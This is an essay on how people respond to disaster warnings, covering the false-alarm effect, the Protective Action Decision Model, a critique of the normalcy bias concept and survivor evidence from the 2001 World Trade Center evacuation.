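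In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used US records from 1986 to 2004 to compare tornado deaths and injuries in areas with different false-alarm ratios. This ratio is the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

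Studies have found mixed evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), asked residents of the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not track their county's record, so false alarms they had not noticed could hardly have reduced their trust.

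Some of the disagreement may be about the size of the false alarm effect. Suppose 60% of people take shelter when warned, and sheltering cuts their risk of death by 80%. For deaths to rise by 12%, the share who shelter would have to fall to about 52%. For a rise of 29%, it would have to fall to about 41%. A survey that relies on people's memories or intentions could miss the smaller drop, but would be less likely to miss the larger one. A modest effect therefore fits the evidence better than a large one or none.

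The effect probably also varies with how often the alarms are wrong and what people learn from them. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarm rates in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, and some groups received advice that was wrong more often. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. Mackie's report suggests that explaining a false alarm afterwards may also help.

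A better test would follow the same households through several years of warnings, recording which ones they received, whether they considered each a false alarm, and what they did next. Until such a study exists, forecasters have to weigh a modest drop in public response against the deaths that a missed warning can cause. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had effects of about equal size on casualties. They concluded that the US National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes.

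## How people decide whether to act on a warning: research from the 1960s to the PADM

People may trust the forecasters, stay calm and still do nothing after a warning. From the 1960s, researchers interviewed survivors of floods, eruptions and chemical accidents to find out what happened between the warning and the response. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry built many of the findings into the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM). *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) sets out a revised version in which a household can stall at any of several steps, and disbelief is only one possible reason.

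### From Denver to Mount St. Helens

About 3,700 families left their homes in the Denver flood of June 1965. Drabek and Boggs (1968), in *Families in Disaster*, interviewed a random sample of 278 of them and found that their first response to the warnings was "marked disbelief", whatever the source. All of these families eventually left despite their initial disbelief. Because the sample included only families who had left, it cannot show how many others disbelieved the warnings and stayed.

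The same interviews showed how families checked what they had heard. *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973) reports that 52% first heard of the flood from radio or television and 26% from friends, neighbours or relatives. Only 9% tried to check with officials. Most looked to people they knew, and tended to leave or stay as those people did. Dynes and Quarantelli concluded that these people influenced the response more than the content of the message did. Charles Fritz, another disaster researcher, had complained that officials expected people to react automatically to the signal "danger".

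Mount St. Helens in Washington State became active in March 1980 after 123 dormant years, which let researchers study a hazard that nobody alive had experienced. In *Threat Perception and Public Response to Volcano Hazard*, Perry, Lindell and Greene (1982) surveyed 230 people in seven nearby communities about the danger they saw, where they got their information and how much they trusted it. According to LibreTexts' *Case Study*, most people nearby had already known that the mountain was a volcano and could name a specific threat from it.

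Mileti and Sorensen (1990) drew on more than 200 studies for *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, which they wrote for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US disaster agency. They found that the response to a warning depended on its source, consistency, credibility and accuracy, as well as on the recipients' age, gender and experience. Mileti and Peek (2000) later stressed the perceptions that people form immediately before they act. People evacuate or shelter largely because they have come to believe that they are in imminent danger and that the action is appropriate. If so, what someone hears in the last hour could lead them to act despite years of indifference to the hazard.

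### What people notice and believe

The PADM starts with three kinds of input: environmental cues, social cues and warnings. Environmental cues are sights, smells and sounds. The roar of a tornado is hard to mistake, but people can easily misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and they cannot sense radiation at all. Social cues come from what other people do, such as neighbours packing a car. Warnings are messages sent from a source through a channel, such as radio or a siren. The fastest channels often carry the least information; a siren, for example, can wake a whole town but does not identify the threat.

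An input has no effect unless people are exposed to it, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but residents routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. On parts of the Oregon coast, mountains block the signal of the national weather radio service. Other warnings reach people but use words that many do not know, such as "millirem", a unit of radiation dose. Lindell and Perry regard exposure, attention and understanding as largely automatic, so people can miss a warning without making any decision about it.

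People who take in the warning then form "core perceptions" of the threat, the possible protective actions and the other people and organisations involved.

People's perception of a threat includes how likely they think it is and whether they expect it to kill or injure them, damage their home or disrupt their work. It also includes how often the hazard comes to mind in daily life, which Lindell and Perry call its intrusiveness.

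People judge a protective action by whether it would protect them and their property and whether it has other uses. They also consider its cost and the time, effort, skill and help from others that it requires. In studies of long-term precautions, however, the correlations between these practical burdens and what people did were small and not statistically significant. Lindell and Perry point out that most of the precautions in those studies needed few resources, so the studies provide little evidence about expensive ones.

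The third perception is of "stakeholders", such as officials, scientists, journalists, employers and other households. People judge how expert and trustworthy they are, and who is responsible for providing protection. Early earthquake research attributed the lack of precautions to a belief that coping with earthquakes was mainly the federal government's job. A household that believes this may fully accept that the danger is real and still wait for someone else to deal with it.

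### Five questions before acting

With these perceptions in place, people go through five stages of decision. Each has a question, given here in simplified form:

| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | Threat belief |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Motivation to act |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of options |
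| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | A plan |
| Protective action implementation | Do I need to do it now? | Action or delay |

Suppose Marta lives beside a river with her husband and her elderly father. At six one evening, her phone shows a flood warning that tells people in "Zone B" to leave. It has rained for two days, and the family across the road is loading a car.

Marta wonders whether the threat is real, because the river is often high in spring. She phones her sister, who has heard nothing. Then she turns on the radio and learns that water is already in the streets of the next town upstream. She now believes a flood is coming, but not that it will reach her, because the alert did not explain where Zone B was. A neighbour shows her on a map that her house is inside the zone.

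She considers moving upstairs, going to a public shelter, or staying with her sister on the hill. If they moved upstairs, the water could cut them off from her father's medicine, and he would find it hard to sleep in a shelter, so she plans to drive to her sister's by the upper road. But the radio said the water would arrive around midnight, so she first spends two hours carrying furniture upstairs. Lindell and Perry report that people often protect property or look for more information when they think they have time to spare. By half past eight she is ready to go, but her husband has the only car and is stuck on the other side of the river.

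Marta believed the warning, knew that it applied to her and had a good plan. But if he does not get through, an official counting the households that stayed will record hers as one that ignored the warning.

The PADM treats the phone call, the radio and the map as parts of a loop. When people cannot answer one of the five questions with a clear yes or no, they work out what they need to know, where they could find it and whether they need it immediately. They then return to the question with what they have learned. Researchers call this checking "milling", and it delayed people leaving the World Trade Center in 2001. Milling can make people more willing to follow official advice, but it always takes time. In some disasters the telephone lines are overloaded and officials are too busy to answer, so people depend on the media and each other. A vague warning can keep people searching until it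 is too late to leave.

The missing car is what Lindell and Perry call an impediment, a circumstance that stops people doing what they intend. Others include disability, having no safe route or destination, and having relatives elsewhere. Families are unlikely to leave until they have reunited or agreed on a place to meet. O'Brien (2016), in *Understanding Psychological Factors that Influence Perceptions of Safe Shelter*, observes that the model's examples are mainly physical, although some people who receive enough warning of a tornado still fail to shelter. The PADM is less useful for explaining why someone who has a basement and knows the way to it does not go there.

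### Where people drop out

An invented example shows how losses at several steps add up. Suppose 90% of a town's residents receive a warning. Of those, 80% believe it, and 70% of the believers feel personally at risk. Of the people who feel at risk, 80% know what to do, and 75% of those are able to do it. The share who act is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 0.30

Most people who reach each step pass it, but only 30 in 100 act. Of the other 70, about 10 never received the warning, 18 did not believe it, 22 did not feel at risk, 10 did not know what to do and 10 could not do it. Even if normalcy bias explained everyone who did not believe the warning or did not feel at risk, it would account for 40 of the 70.

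If everyone who received the warning believed it, the share acting would rise only to 38%. If they all also felt at risk, it would rise to 54%. If instead everyone who felt at risk knew what to do and could do it, the share would rise to 50%. The example suggests that an official who tries only to convince people will leave many of them at home, though it does not show that practical help works better than persuasion when two steps are improved in each case.

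In practice, the steps also affect each other. A message that tells people exactly where to go may make the danger more believable, so improving one step could improve another. Multiplication alone isn't enough to decide how best to spend a warning budget.

### The PADM and protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 for health warnings. It also separates beliefs about a danger from beliefs about the response. In the theory's later form, people assess how severe and likely the harm is. They also assess whether an action would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) and how much money, time or effort it would take.

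Lindell and Perry see their own concept of whether an action works as similar but broader, because it includes the action's other uses. A larger difference concerns ability. Self-efficacy is a belief about oneself, such as "I could never manage that". The PADM instead covers what people think an action requires, such as two hours, a car and a neighbour's help. An emergency manager can check that belief and correct it if it is wrong. If residents think that bolting a bookcase to a wall takes a professional, a demonstration may help more than another leaflet about earthquakes.

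Listing the demands of each action also helps a manager choose which one to promote first. Self-efficacy may be more useful when there is only one action to consider, as in Lindell and Perry's example of losing weight. The PADM also gives more attention to other people, so it covers both Marta's neighbour with the map and her opinion of the officials who sent the alert.

### Poor information or poor thinking?

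Lindell and Perry write that research suggests people respond badly to disasters more often because of inadequate information than because of defective thinking, which goes against the popular idea of normalcy bias. Good examples are Saragosa and notices that tell people to boil their drinking water but not whether to boil water for making ice or brushing their teeth.

Other cases are harder to classify. Many people wait until the last minute to leave before a hurricane, without allowing for delays from bad weather and traffic. Perhaps nobody told them about the delays, or perhaps they knew and assumed they would get through anyway. Lindell and Perry also accept that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite contrary evidence, which is close to the definition of normalcy bias. Their claim is therefore about which cause is more common, and they give no count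 of cases to support it.

A survey of people living near petrochemical plants offers an indirect test. Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, used telephone interviews with 400 residents in each of 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012. The community was at high risk of a chemical release, and the recommended response to a release was to shelter indoors. Residents' views of the protective action and of stakeholder norms (what others expect) predicted whether they intended to shelter, but their perception of the threat did not.

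Local safety campaigns used a character called Wally Wise Guy to promote sheltering. Residents' views of Wally correlated with their intention to shelter, and his advice that sheltering works predicted that intention. This fits the idea that people need to know what to do and believe it will help. It is weaker evidence that Wally changed anyone's mind, since residents who already favoured sheltering may have liked him more.

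The result for threat perception may also reflect the place more than people in general. If almost everyone near a chemical plant agrees that it is dangerous, a survey has few doubters to compare them with. Suppose 380 of 400 residents believe in the threat and 70% of them intend to shelter, compared with half of the other 20. That 20-point gap would just miss the usual standard of statistical significance. Belief could still be necessary for action there, even though differences in belief did not predict intentions. It is also easier to say on the phone that you would stay indoors than to decide to do so while your child is still at school.

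The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, allowed researchers to study what people did after a real chemical accident. A freight train derailed there on 3 February 2023, and 11 of the derailed cars carried hazardous material. Three days later, responders burned the remaining vinyl chloride because they feared an explosion. That summer, Toland, Whelton and colleagues surveyed households for *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?* (2024). They received 259 valid responses, of which 181 were complete enough for their main analysis. They studied three household actions: requesting air, water or soil tests; moving away; and changing air filters or using purifiers.

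Residents had very little official advice on any of these. About half the respondents requested tests, but only 62% of those who asked got them. Among people who received results, 73% found them hard to understand and 75% did not trust their accuracy. The information problems began well before the public warning, because the authorities had trouble establishing which chemicals were present and how dangerous they were. Toland and colleagues note that research on the PADM usually assumes somebody has already identified the hazard.

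People who thought the official response was unfair were more likely to request tests and to change filters or use purifiers. Relocating, or trying to, was more common among renters, people whom officials had told it was unsafe to stay at home, and people who thought officials had communicated badly. But the survey took place about six months after the accident, so some of these opinions could have resulted from the actions they seemed to predict. For example, some residents may have decided the response was unfair only after they had asked for a test and waited in vain.

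The East Palestine results do not confirm the petrochemical finding about threat perception. Measures of "risk perception" predicted none of the three actions, but they covered trust and views of expert knowledge, not how likely or serious people thought the harm would be. Seeing soot at home, a more direct sign of danger, was at most weakly associated with asking for tests and changing filters.

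Of the people who had received some kind of safety warning, 83% took at least one of the three actions, compared with 64% of those who had not. Many people therefore seem to have protected themselves without waiting for instructions, though probably fewer than 64%. The survey asked whether households had changed their heating or cooling filter since the accident, and some would have done so in those months anyway.

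Researchers can also overstate how many people did nothing if they count only those who followed the instruction. Toland and colleagues cite studies of a 2010 water emergency in Boston, in which 39% of respondents did not boil their water as instructed. About 77% drank bottled water, which protected them just as well.

Together, these studies support a modest version of Lindell and Perry's claim. Missing or confusing information is a common obstacle, and convincing people of the danger is often not enough. Neither survey measured defective thinking, so neither can show that it is a less common obstacle. Trials that give different people different messages are a better way to find out how far information alone can change what people do.

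### Weaknesses of the model

FEMA has used the PADM to organise official advice. Its review of more than 120 papers on evacuation and sheltering sought to answer five questions drawn from the model, according to the International Association of Fire Chiefs' notice *FEMA Released Research Findings to Improve Public Messaging for Evacuations and Sheltering-in-Place* (2021).

Lindell and Perry acknowledge that few people follow every step in order. If a police officer tells a family to get out, they may leave without comparing options. Allowing for this makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute, because almost any behaviour fits a model in which households can skip steps or go back to earlier ones.

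Its predictions about causes are easier to test. For instance, experience of a hazard should lead people to take precautions only because it makes them see a greater risk. If so, among people who see the same risk, those with more experience should be no more likely to take precautions. The few studies that tested such chains found that the earlier factor often still had some effect of its own. Most studies could not test these chains because they predicted a single outcome from a list of factors. Researchers later tried a fuller test with residents warned of hurricanes Katrina and Rita.

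Lindell and Perry say it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves, and they are unsure whether their three core perceptions explain enough of the variation between households. At East Palestine, the statistical model for relocation correctly identified only 14% of the people who had moved or were trying to. Researchers are also better at predicting whether people will evacuate than when they will leave. Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to decide, though an open road can flood during an hour's delay.

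Most of the evidence comes from interviews after the event, which leave out people who died. Survivors' memories may also shift to fit what they did and how it turned out, so that people who fled remember taking the warning seriously from the start, and people who stayed safely at home remember having good reasons to doubt it.

Evidence is thinnest for events that nobody has experienced. In the PADM, perceptions of a threat depend partly on how recently, often and severely a hazard has affected people. When people have never experienced the hazard, researchers often have to ask them about an imaginary emergency. For *Understanding Public Response to Nuclear Power Plant Protective Actions*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored focus groups and a national telephone survey of people living near nuclear plants. Such a survey can show whether people find the official instructions believable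 and practical, but it cannot reproduce the neighbours packing their cars or the conflicting radio reports that are central to the decision in the PADM.

There are few real cases, and they differ in ways that inexperience alone cannot explain. Officials at Armero and families near Three Mile Island had never lived through such an emergency, yet the officials did too little, while far more families left than were advised to.

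## Whether normalcy bias is a real psychological construct

Lindell and Perry doubt that defective thinking, best known as normalcy bias, causes most poor responses to disasters. Psychologists would call normalcy bias a construct, which is something, like anxiety, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from what people say and do. A construct can explain behaviour only if researchers can detect it apart from that behaviour. If the only sign of a family's normalcy bias is that they stayed at home, saying they had it only restates that they stayed.

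### From disaster research to popular psychology

Researchers described the pattern well before the term became popular, as Drabek and Boggs did in their 1968 study of the Denver flood.

The usual Japanese term, *seijōka no henken*, is a translation of "normalcy bias", according to Osanai (2014) in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy Bias and the Effectiveness of Disaster Information"). Osamu Hiroi of the University of Tokyo and others seem to have begun using the Japanese term in disaster research around 1989. If so, the English term was in use several years before Omer and Alon (1994), in *The continuity principle*, gave it a definition that later writers adopted.

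Haim Omer and Nahman Alon were reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health centres and had helped to coordinate the agencies that dealt with victims of the Gulf War. They defined normalcy bias as underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would bring, and "abnormalcy bias" as underestimating how well victims can cope. Officials who withhold a warning because they expect panic are showing abnormalcy bias.

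Osanai describes normalcy bias as a defence against stress, in which people convince themselves that an unpleasant situation is not real. His example is someone who finds last year's clothes too tight and blames the laundry. By contrast, Omer and Alon's definition could apply to a planner who is not frightened but has miscalculated.

Popular writers then stretched the term further. Ripley (2005) used it in a Time magazine article, *How to Get Out Alive*, when discussing plane crashes, hurricanes and the World Trade Center, and followed the article with a book, *The Unthinkable* (2008). In *You Are Not So Smart*, the journalist David McRaney applied the term both to people with days of warning and to people with only seconds. By then it covered both a family that doubts a forecast of a storm three days away and a passenger who sits still in a burning plane.

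### Where the 70 to 80% figure comes from

Many accounts also claim that most people show the bias in a disaster. In io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* (2013), Esther Inglis-Arkell put the figure at about 70% but named no study. Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias* gave no percentage in a version archived in 2014 or later. Editors afterwards added "about 80%" and cited the io9 article, although it gives 70%.

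Inglis-Arkell's most likely source is Ripley's Time article, one of the four sources she lists. Ripley wrote that 10 to 15% of people in disasters stay calm and act efficiently, while another 15% or less weep, scream or otherwise hinder the evacuation. She wrote that most of the rest do very little, quoting the British psychologist John Leach's description of them as "stunned and bewildered". Inglis-Arkell gave 10 to 15% for each of the smaller groups. Subtracting both from 100% leaves 70 to 80%, which would account for both versions of the claim. The match is not proof, because Ripley also gave an unrelated 70% figure, the minimum share of World Trade Center survivors who spoke to others before trying to leave.

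Leach's own estimates have circulated in several forms. In *When Disaster Strikes*, Robinson and Higgins (2012) took their version from his 1994 book, *Survival Psychology*. The diving newsletter Undercurrent quoted slightly different numbers, and The Week's *They lived to tell the tale* presented a rounded version as his "Theory of 10-80-10".

The three groups are older than Leach's book. In *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst described how people behave in successive phases of a disaster. Jones, Harris and colleagues report his estimates in *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*. Their wording and numbers are close enough to Leach's to suggest that Leach drew on Tyhurst's estimates.

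| Estimate | Calm and effective | Stunned or dazed | Agitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyhurst, in Jones and colleagues | 12–25% | 60–75% | 10–25% |
| Leach, in Robinson and Higgins | 10–25% | 65–80% | 10–15% |
| Leach, in Undercurrent | 10–20% | about 75% | not given |
| Leach, in The Week | about 10% | about 80% | about 10% |
| Ripley | 10–15% | "vast majority" | 15% or less |
| io9 | 10–15% | about 70%, as "normalcy bias" | 10–15% |

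Tyhurst's groups cover people at the moment of impact, when the tornado or explosion has already struck. Jones and colleagues discuss denial ("it cannot happen to me") separately, as a reaction in the periods before impact. The percentage of people stunned by a disaster has therefore been misapplied to people who disbelieve a warning.

### Why freezing is different

*Why people freeze in an emergency* (Leach, 2004) analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. Witnesses often described victims who froze, and Leach attributed the freezing to limits on how fast people can process information as events unfold. His *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency* (2005) proposed that time pressure interferes with the mental system that controls attention. Neither explanation requires victims to believe that the situation is normal.

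The collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977 illustrates the difference between freezing and believing that everything is fine. After a KLM plane tore open a Pan Am 747, the Pan Am passengers had at least 60 seconds before fire engulfed their plane, but 326 of the 396 people on board died. Floy Heck, who survived, recalled that she could not speak or move and that her mind was almost blank. She did not describe thinking that everything was fine. Her husband, who had studied the safety diagram before take-off, ordered her out.

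People can also freeze when there is no disaster, so disbelief in a disaster can't explain every case of freezing. In an experiment Ripley reports, the psychologist Daniel Johnson asked people to perform unfamiliar but basic tasks under pressure. About 45% stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or longer.

The distinction affects which measures could help. Rehearsing the way to the exit may save someone who would otherwise freeze, but it will not persuade a family to leave if they think the river won't flood.

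The 70 to 80% figure also doesn't predict how many people will ignore a warning, because the share who stay varies widely. Before Hurricane Carla, about 57% stayed at home or within their communities. Robinson and Higgins report that 82% of those involved failed to evacuate during a chemical fire at Ephrata, Pennsylvania, in 1990. Osanai reports that only 1 to 2% evacuated after Japanese landslide warnings over about five years. If a constant proportion of people had the bias and it determined what they did, these figures would be much closer.

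### What researchers would have to measure

Omer and Alon's definition is the most useful one available because "underestimating" implies a comparison, so a researcher who uses it has to state what estimate the evidence supported at the time.

Suppose an office fire alarm has gone off 100 times, and only two of those alarms were for real fires. Someone who hears it again and assumes there is no fire has made a good estimate. Then she smells smoke, which is 50 times as likely if there is a fire as if there is not. That raises the odds of a fire from 2:98 to 100:98, a chance of about 51%. If she still thinks the chance is 5%, she has underestimated the danger. If she thinks it is 50% but stays to finish an email, her estimate is about right and her mistake is staying.

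The same comparison is missing when people infer the bias from low evacuation rates. Osanai attributes the response to landslide warnings partly to normalcy bias. But suppose a warning covers 10,000 households and landslides then hit five of them. The average household had a 0.05% chance of being hit. If the loss avoided by leaving is 1,000 times the burden of leaving, the cost-loss threshold is 0.1%, so most of those households were right to stay. A household at the foot of a steep slope may have been badly wrong. Researchers could tell these cases apart only if they knew the risk at each house and what each family thought it was.

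They would also have to distinguish normalcy bias from several better-known ideas. Optimism bias, for example, is the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. A researcher could ask residents how likely a disaster is to damage their own house, and then ask about a similar house across the road. Someone with optimism bias would give a lower estimate for their own house, whereas someone who sees the whole situation as normal would give a low estimate for both. By this test, Osanai's definition of normalcy bias, which includes the feeling that "I will be all right", describes optimism bias just as much.

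People in denial reject information because it frightens them. If that is why they disbelieve a warning, a more frightening version should make them disbelieve it more, at least when they see no way to protect themselves. If they have only misjudged the evidence, stronger evidence should help.

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, and people can have it while judging the danger correctly. For example, a family might already be staying with relatives on high ground when a flood warning arrives. Status quo bias would tend to keep them there, but if they thought the river was behaving normally, they would drive home as planned.

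Ordinary procrastination can look like disbelief too. Toshio Fujimi of Kyoto University gave a public lecture in 2022, *大切だとわかっているのに災害の備えをしない心のしくみ*, on why people do not prepare for disasters even though they know it matters. He described a survey with 2,055 responses in which 91% of people wanted to see a hazard map but only 45% had ever looked at one. So at least 46% wanted to see a map but never had, and most of them presumably thought the danger was worth knowing about. Fujimi distinguished normalcy bias from another problem, in which people know about a danger but cannot feel that it concerns them.

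Finally, the measure has to predict behaviour. Researchers would score people before an emergency, or at the latest before they decided what to do, and then check whether high scorers took less protective action than lower scorers who had the same warning and means of escape.

### Attempts to measure it

The Tokyo survey in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?* (Toyama and Nagamine, 2022) comes closer to this than most studies. Toyama and Nagamine asked 710 adults in their twenties to sixties online how they saw the pandemic. They compared the answers with whether people restrained their own behaviour, how angry they were at people who had caught the virus, and how stressed or depressed they felt. They also looked at behaviour two months later, which a one-time survey cannot measure.

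Toyama and Nagamine concluded that normalcy bias can occur even during an event as long as a pandemic. Their analysis covered how infectious people thought the virus was, how much risk they saw in the outside world, and how safe they felt. These perceptions were linked to different responses. That fits poorly with the idea of a single bias, which should appear in all three and affect behaviour in much the same way.

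People who feel safe may also be right. A healthy 25-year-old in Tokyo could have judged correctly that the virus was unlikely to kill him and still have been careless about infecting others. To show that his judgement was biased, a researcher would have to compare it with the actual risk for someone of his age and health.

The result for later behaviour is the most informative, and it provides little support for normalcy bias. Awareness of self-restraint and of ways to prevent infection predicted who would fail to restrain themselves two months later. In PADM terms, these are closer to perceptions of a protective action than of a threat. Such a link could also be statistically significant but very weak, since in a sample of 710 a correlation of only about 0.07 is significant and accounts for about half of 1% of the differences between people.

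Miyamura and Tanaka (2016), in *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, compared a 2014 survey on evacuation with one from the same area just after the 2011 earthquake, and sorted residents into five stages of awareness. They concluded that normalcy bias kept residents from preparing for natural disasters, and that having people close to them, especially emotionally close, reduced this bias. However, someone with family nearby has more to lose, more people to remind them of the danger and more help with preparing. Any of these could lead to better preparation without changing how the person reads signs of danger.

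### Yamori's critique

The most thorough challenge to the concept came from Japanese disaster psychology, where the idea had become central. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, accepted that it had been useful for identifying the over-optimistic decisions people often make after an alert. But he argued that the bias develops largely afterwards, as people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong when they face the alert itself.

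His argument starts from social constructionism, the view that people work out together what an event means. Suppose a siren sounds at six in the evening. A man looks out of the window, phones a neighbour and turns on the television. He has still not decided whether the situation is normal or an emergency when the water arrives at nine. A week later an interviewer asks why he did not leave, and he says, "I thought it would be all right." By then everyone knows there was a flood, so his three hours of uncertainty look like a mistaken belief that he was safe.

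Yamori traced the misconception to assumptions observers make when explaining what people did before and after an alert. In the example, the interviewer assumes that there was already a definite emergency at six o'clock and that the man failed to see it. If the water had not come, the man could have spent the evening in the same way and nobody would have asked him about it. The selection problem therefore affects the evidence for the bias as well as the evidence about ignored warnings.

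Yamori also examined the good and bad effects of the misconception on disaster policy. If officials believe that the public misreads warnings, it is natural for them to issue more or stronger ones, and he considered current practice too dependent on information. He proposed replacing normalcy bias with the "co-construction of social reality", in which sirens and neighbours' actions are among the things that contribute to a shared understanding of whether there is an emergency. Miyamura and Tanaka's finding about close relationships fits this idea at least as well as it fits a bias in individual residents.

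The problem with Yamori's critique is that showing the bias is weak during an alert requires the same evidence as showing it is strong, namely a record of what people believe at the time. Researchers could send residents a short questionnaire during a flood warning asking how likely their street is to flood, then ask them a month later what they had thought. If residents gave an average of 30% during the warning but remembered 10%, hindsight would have created most of the apparent complacency. If they gave 10% during the warning when the forecast supported 40%, Yamori would be wrong about that flood.

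In a few cases, people also seem to have expressed the belief at the time. One is the last radio conversation of Armero's mayor, but even there, poor information about mudflows could explain the belief without any bias.

### The case for keeping the concept

Lindell himself gives the concept a reasonable defence. He told Ripley that most people go their whole lives without a disaster, so the most reasonable first reaction is "This can't possibly be happening to me." He saw the same tendency when officials asked whole populations to evacuate. The PADM also allows for it.

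On this account, it is sensible to assume at first that nothing is wrong, because most alarms and strange noises turn out to be nothing. The bias would be giving up that assumption too slowly. This claim is specific enough to test, and some cases seem to support it. At Ephrata, workers had concluded from earlier experience that the fire would not affect them, but some later reported having been close enough to get burn holes in their jackets. A badly worded warning does not easily explain this.

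Robinson and Bridges (2011), in *Survival*, cite a simulated road tunnel fire in which people stayed with their cars even when smoke hid the vehicles. Researchers could watch this happen, so it answers part of Yamori's objection by showing that people did fail to act, whatever they said later. It does not show why they stayed. They may have thought the smoke was harmless, followed the other drivers, or not known where to go.

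Robinson and Higgins show how easily one label can cover different causes. Their category of denial includes people who have learned from false alarms, distrust the source, copy those around them or do not know what to do. One passenger on the cruise ship Costa Concordia at first disbelieved a warning that the ship was sinking because it came from a dancer, and "they do drama". An announcement from the captain might have convinced that passenger, but it would not help someone who believed the warning and could not find a lifeboat.

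### Which uses are safe

"Normalcy bias" is a safe label for a pattern when there is evidence that people interpreted signs of danger as ordinary. The label fits the Denver families who disbelieved the first flood warnings. The number of people who stayed home is not enough to justify it, because people stay for many other reasons.

Citing normalcy bias as the cause of someone's inaction requires much more evidence. Suppose two neighbours stay home before a flood that forecasters gave a 40% chance of reaching their street. One writes in a message that evening that the chance is 2%, although she has seen the forecast and has a car outside. Normalcy bias plausibly explains why she stayed, provided she did not simply distrust the forecasters. The other writes that the flood is probably coming but that he cannot move his mother. Normalcy bias would be the wrong explanation for him, and more alarming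 forecasts would not have helped.

There is no good evidence that normalcy bias is a trait that some people have more of than others. To show that it is, researchers would have to find that the same people discount warnings of floods, fires and epidemics over several years, and that optimism or distrust of officials doesn't fully explain this. The Tokyo survey followed people for only two months of one pandemic, so it could not show this. Disaster psychologists still use the label, and *How to recognize cognitive biases in risk perception in case of disasters* (2018) presents normalcy bias as one of the errors that lead people to evacuate too late. That is a reasonable hypothesis about some of the people who stay, but officials who apply it to all of them may blame the public without checking whether the warning arrived, made sense and left time to get out.

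## The World Trade Center, 2001

The attack on the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001 left unusually detailed evidence of what people did between the first sign of danger and the decision to leave. Researchers need such evidence to find out whether people dismiss signs of danger. About 17,400 people were in the twin towers when a hijacked airliner hit the first one, and around 99% of those who started below the floors the planes struck got out. Most survivors did something else before leaving, such as talking to colleagues or fetching a bag.

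### The timeline

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46:30 | A plane hits floors 93 to 99 of the North Tower |
| 9:00 | Loudspeakers in the South Tower tell people to return to their offices |
| 9:02 | A second announcement says they may leave if conditions on their floor warrant it |
| 9:02:59 | A plane hits floors 78 to 84 of the South Tower |
| 9:58:59 | The South Tower collapses |
| 10:28:22 | The North Tower collapses |

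*Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) reconstructed these events for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The first plane destroyed all three stairwells in the North Tower as far down as the 92nd floor. More than 1,300 people above the 91st floor had no way out, so a quicker decision to leave could not have saved them.

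People in the South Tower had sixteen and a half minutes when they could still leave by any route, but they received contradictory advice. At 8:53, a man on the 95th floor phoned the police of the Port Authority, the public body that ran the site, and asked whether to evacuate all his people. The officer told him to evacuate everyone. The 9:00 announcement, however, described the building as secure.

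The announcement had some logic. The towers' emergency plans called for moving only the people near a fire, and this fire was in another building. Staff also had to consider how a second evacuation would affect people leaving the North Tower and the crews going in.

The calculation was different for an office worker. An hour away from work is about 1/350,000 of the forty years of life a worker might lose by staying, so by the cost-loss rule even a tiny chance of dying upstairs justified leaving if the way out was safe. Debris was falling on the plaza, but within about ten minutes of the first impact officials were sending people through the underground shopping concourse.

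### Who the researchers asked

For its main survey, NIST drew a random sample from the list of people with security badges and interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, 440 from the North Tower and 363 from the South. It also held about 225 longer interviews face to face. To prepare its questions, it analysed 745 published accounts from 435 survivors.

*The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had left the towers. The Columbia University team recruited them from the badge list and a city health registry. Because this was a convenience sample, its percentages are less reliable than NIST's for describing everyone in the towers.

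A British project collected the third main set of interviews, the High-Rise Evacuation Evaluation Database (HEED). *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) lists three analyses of these interviews, with samples of 126, 240 and 252 people.

All three projects share the usual weaknesses of interviews with survivors, whose memories can shift and who cannot speak for the dead.

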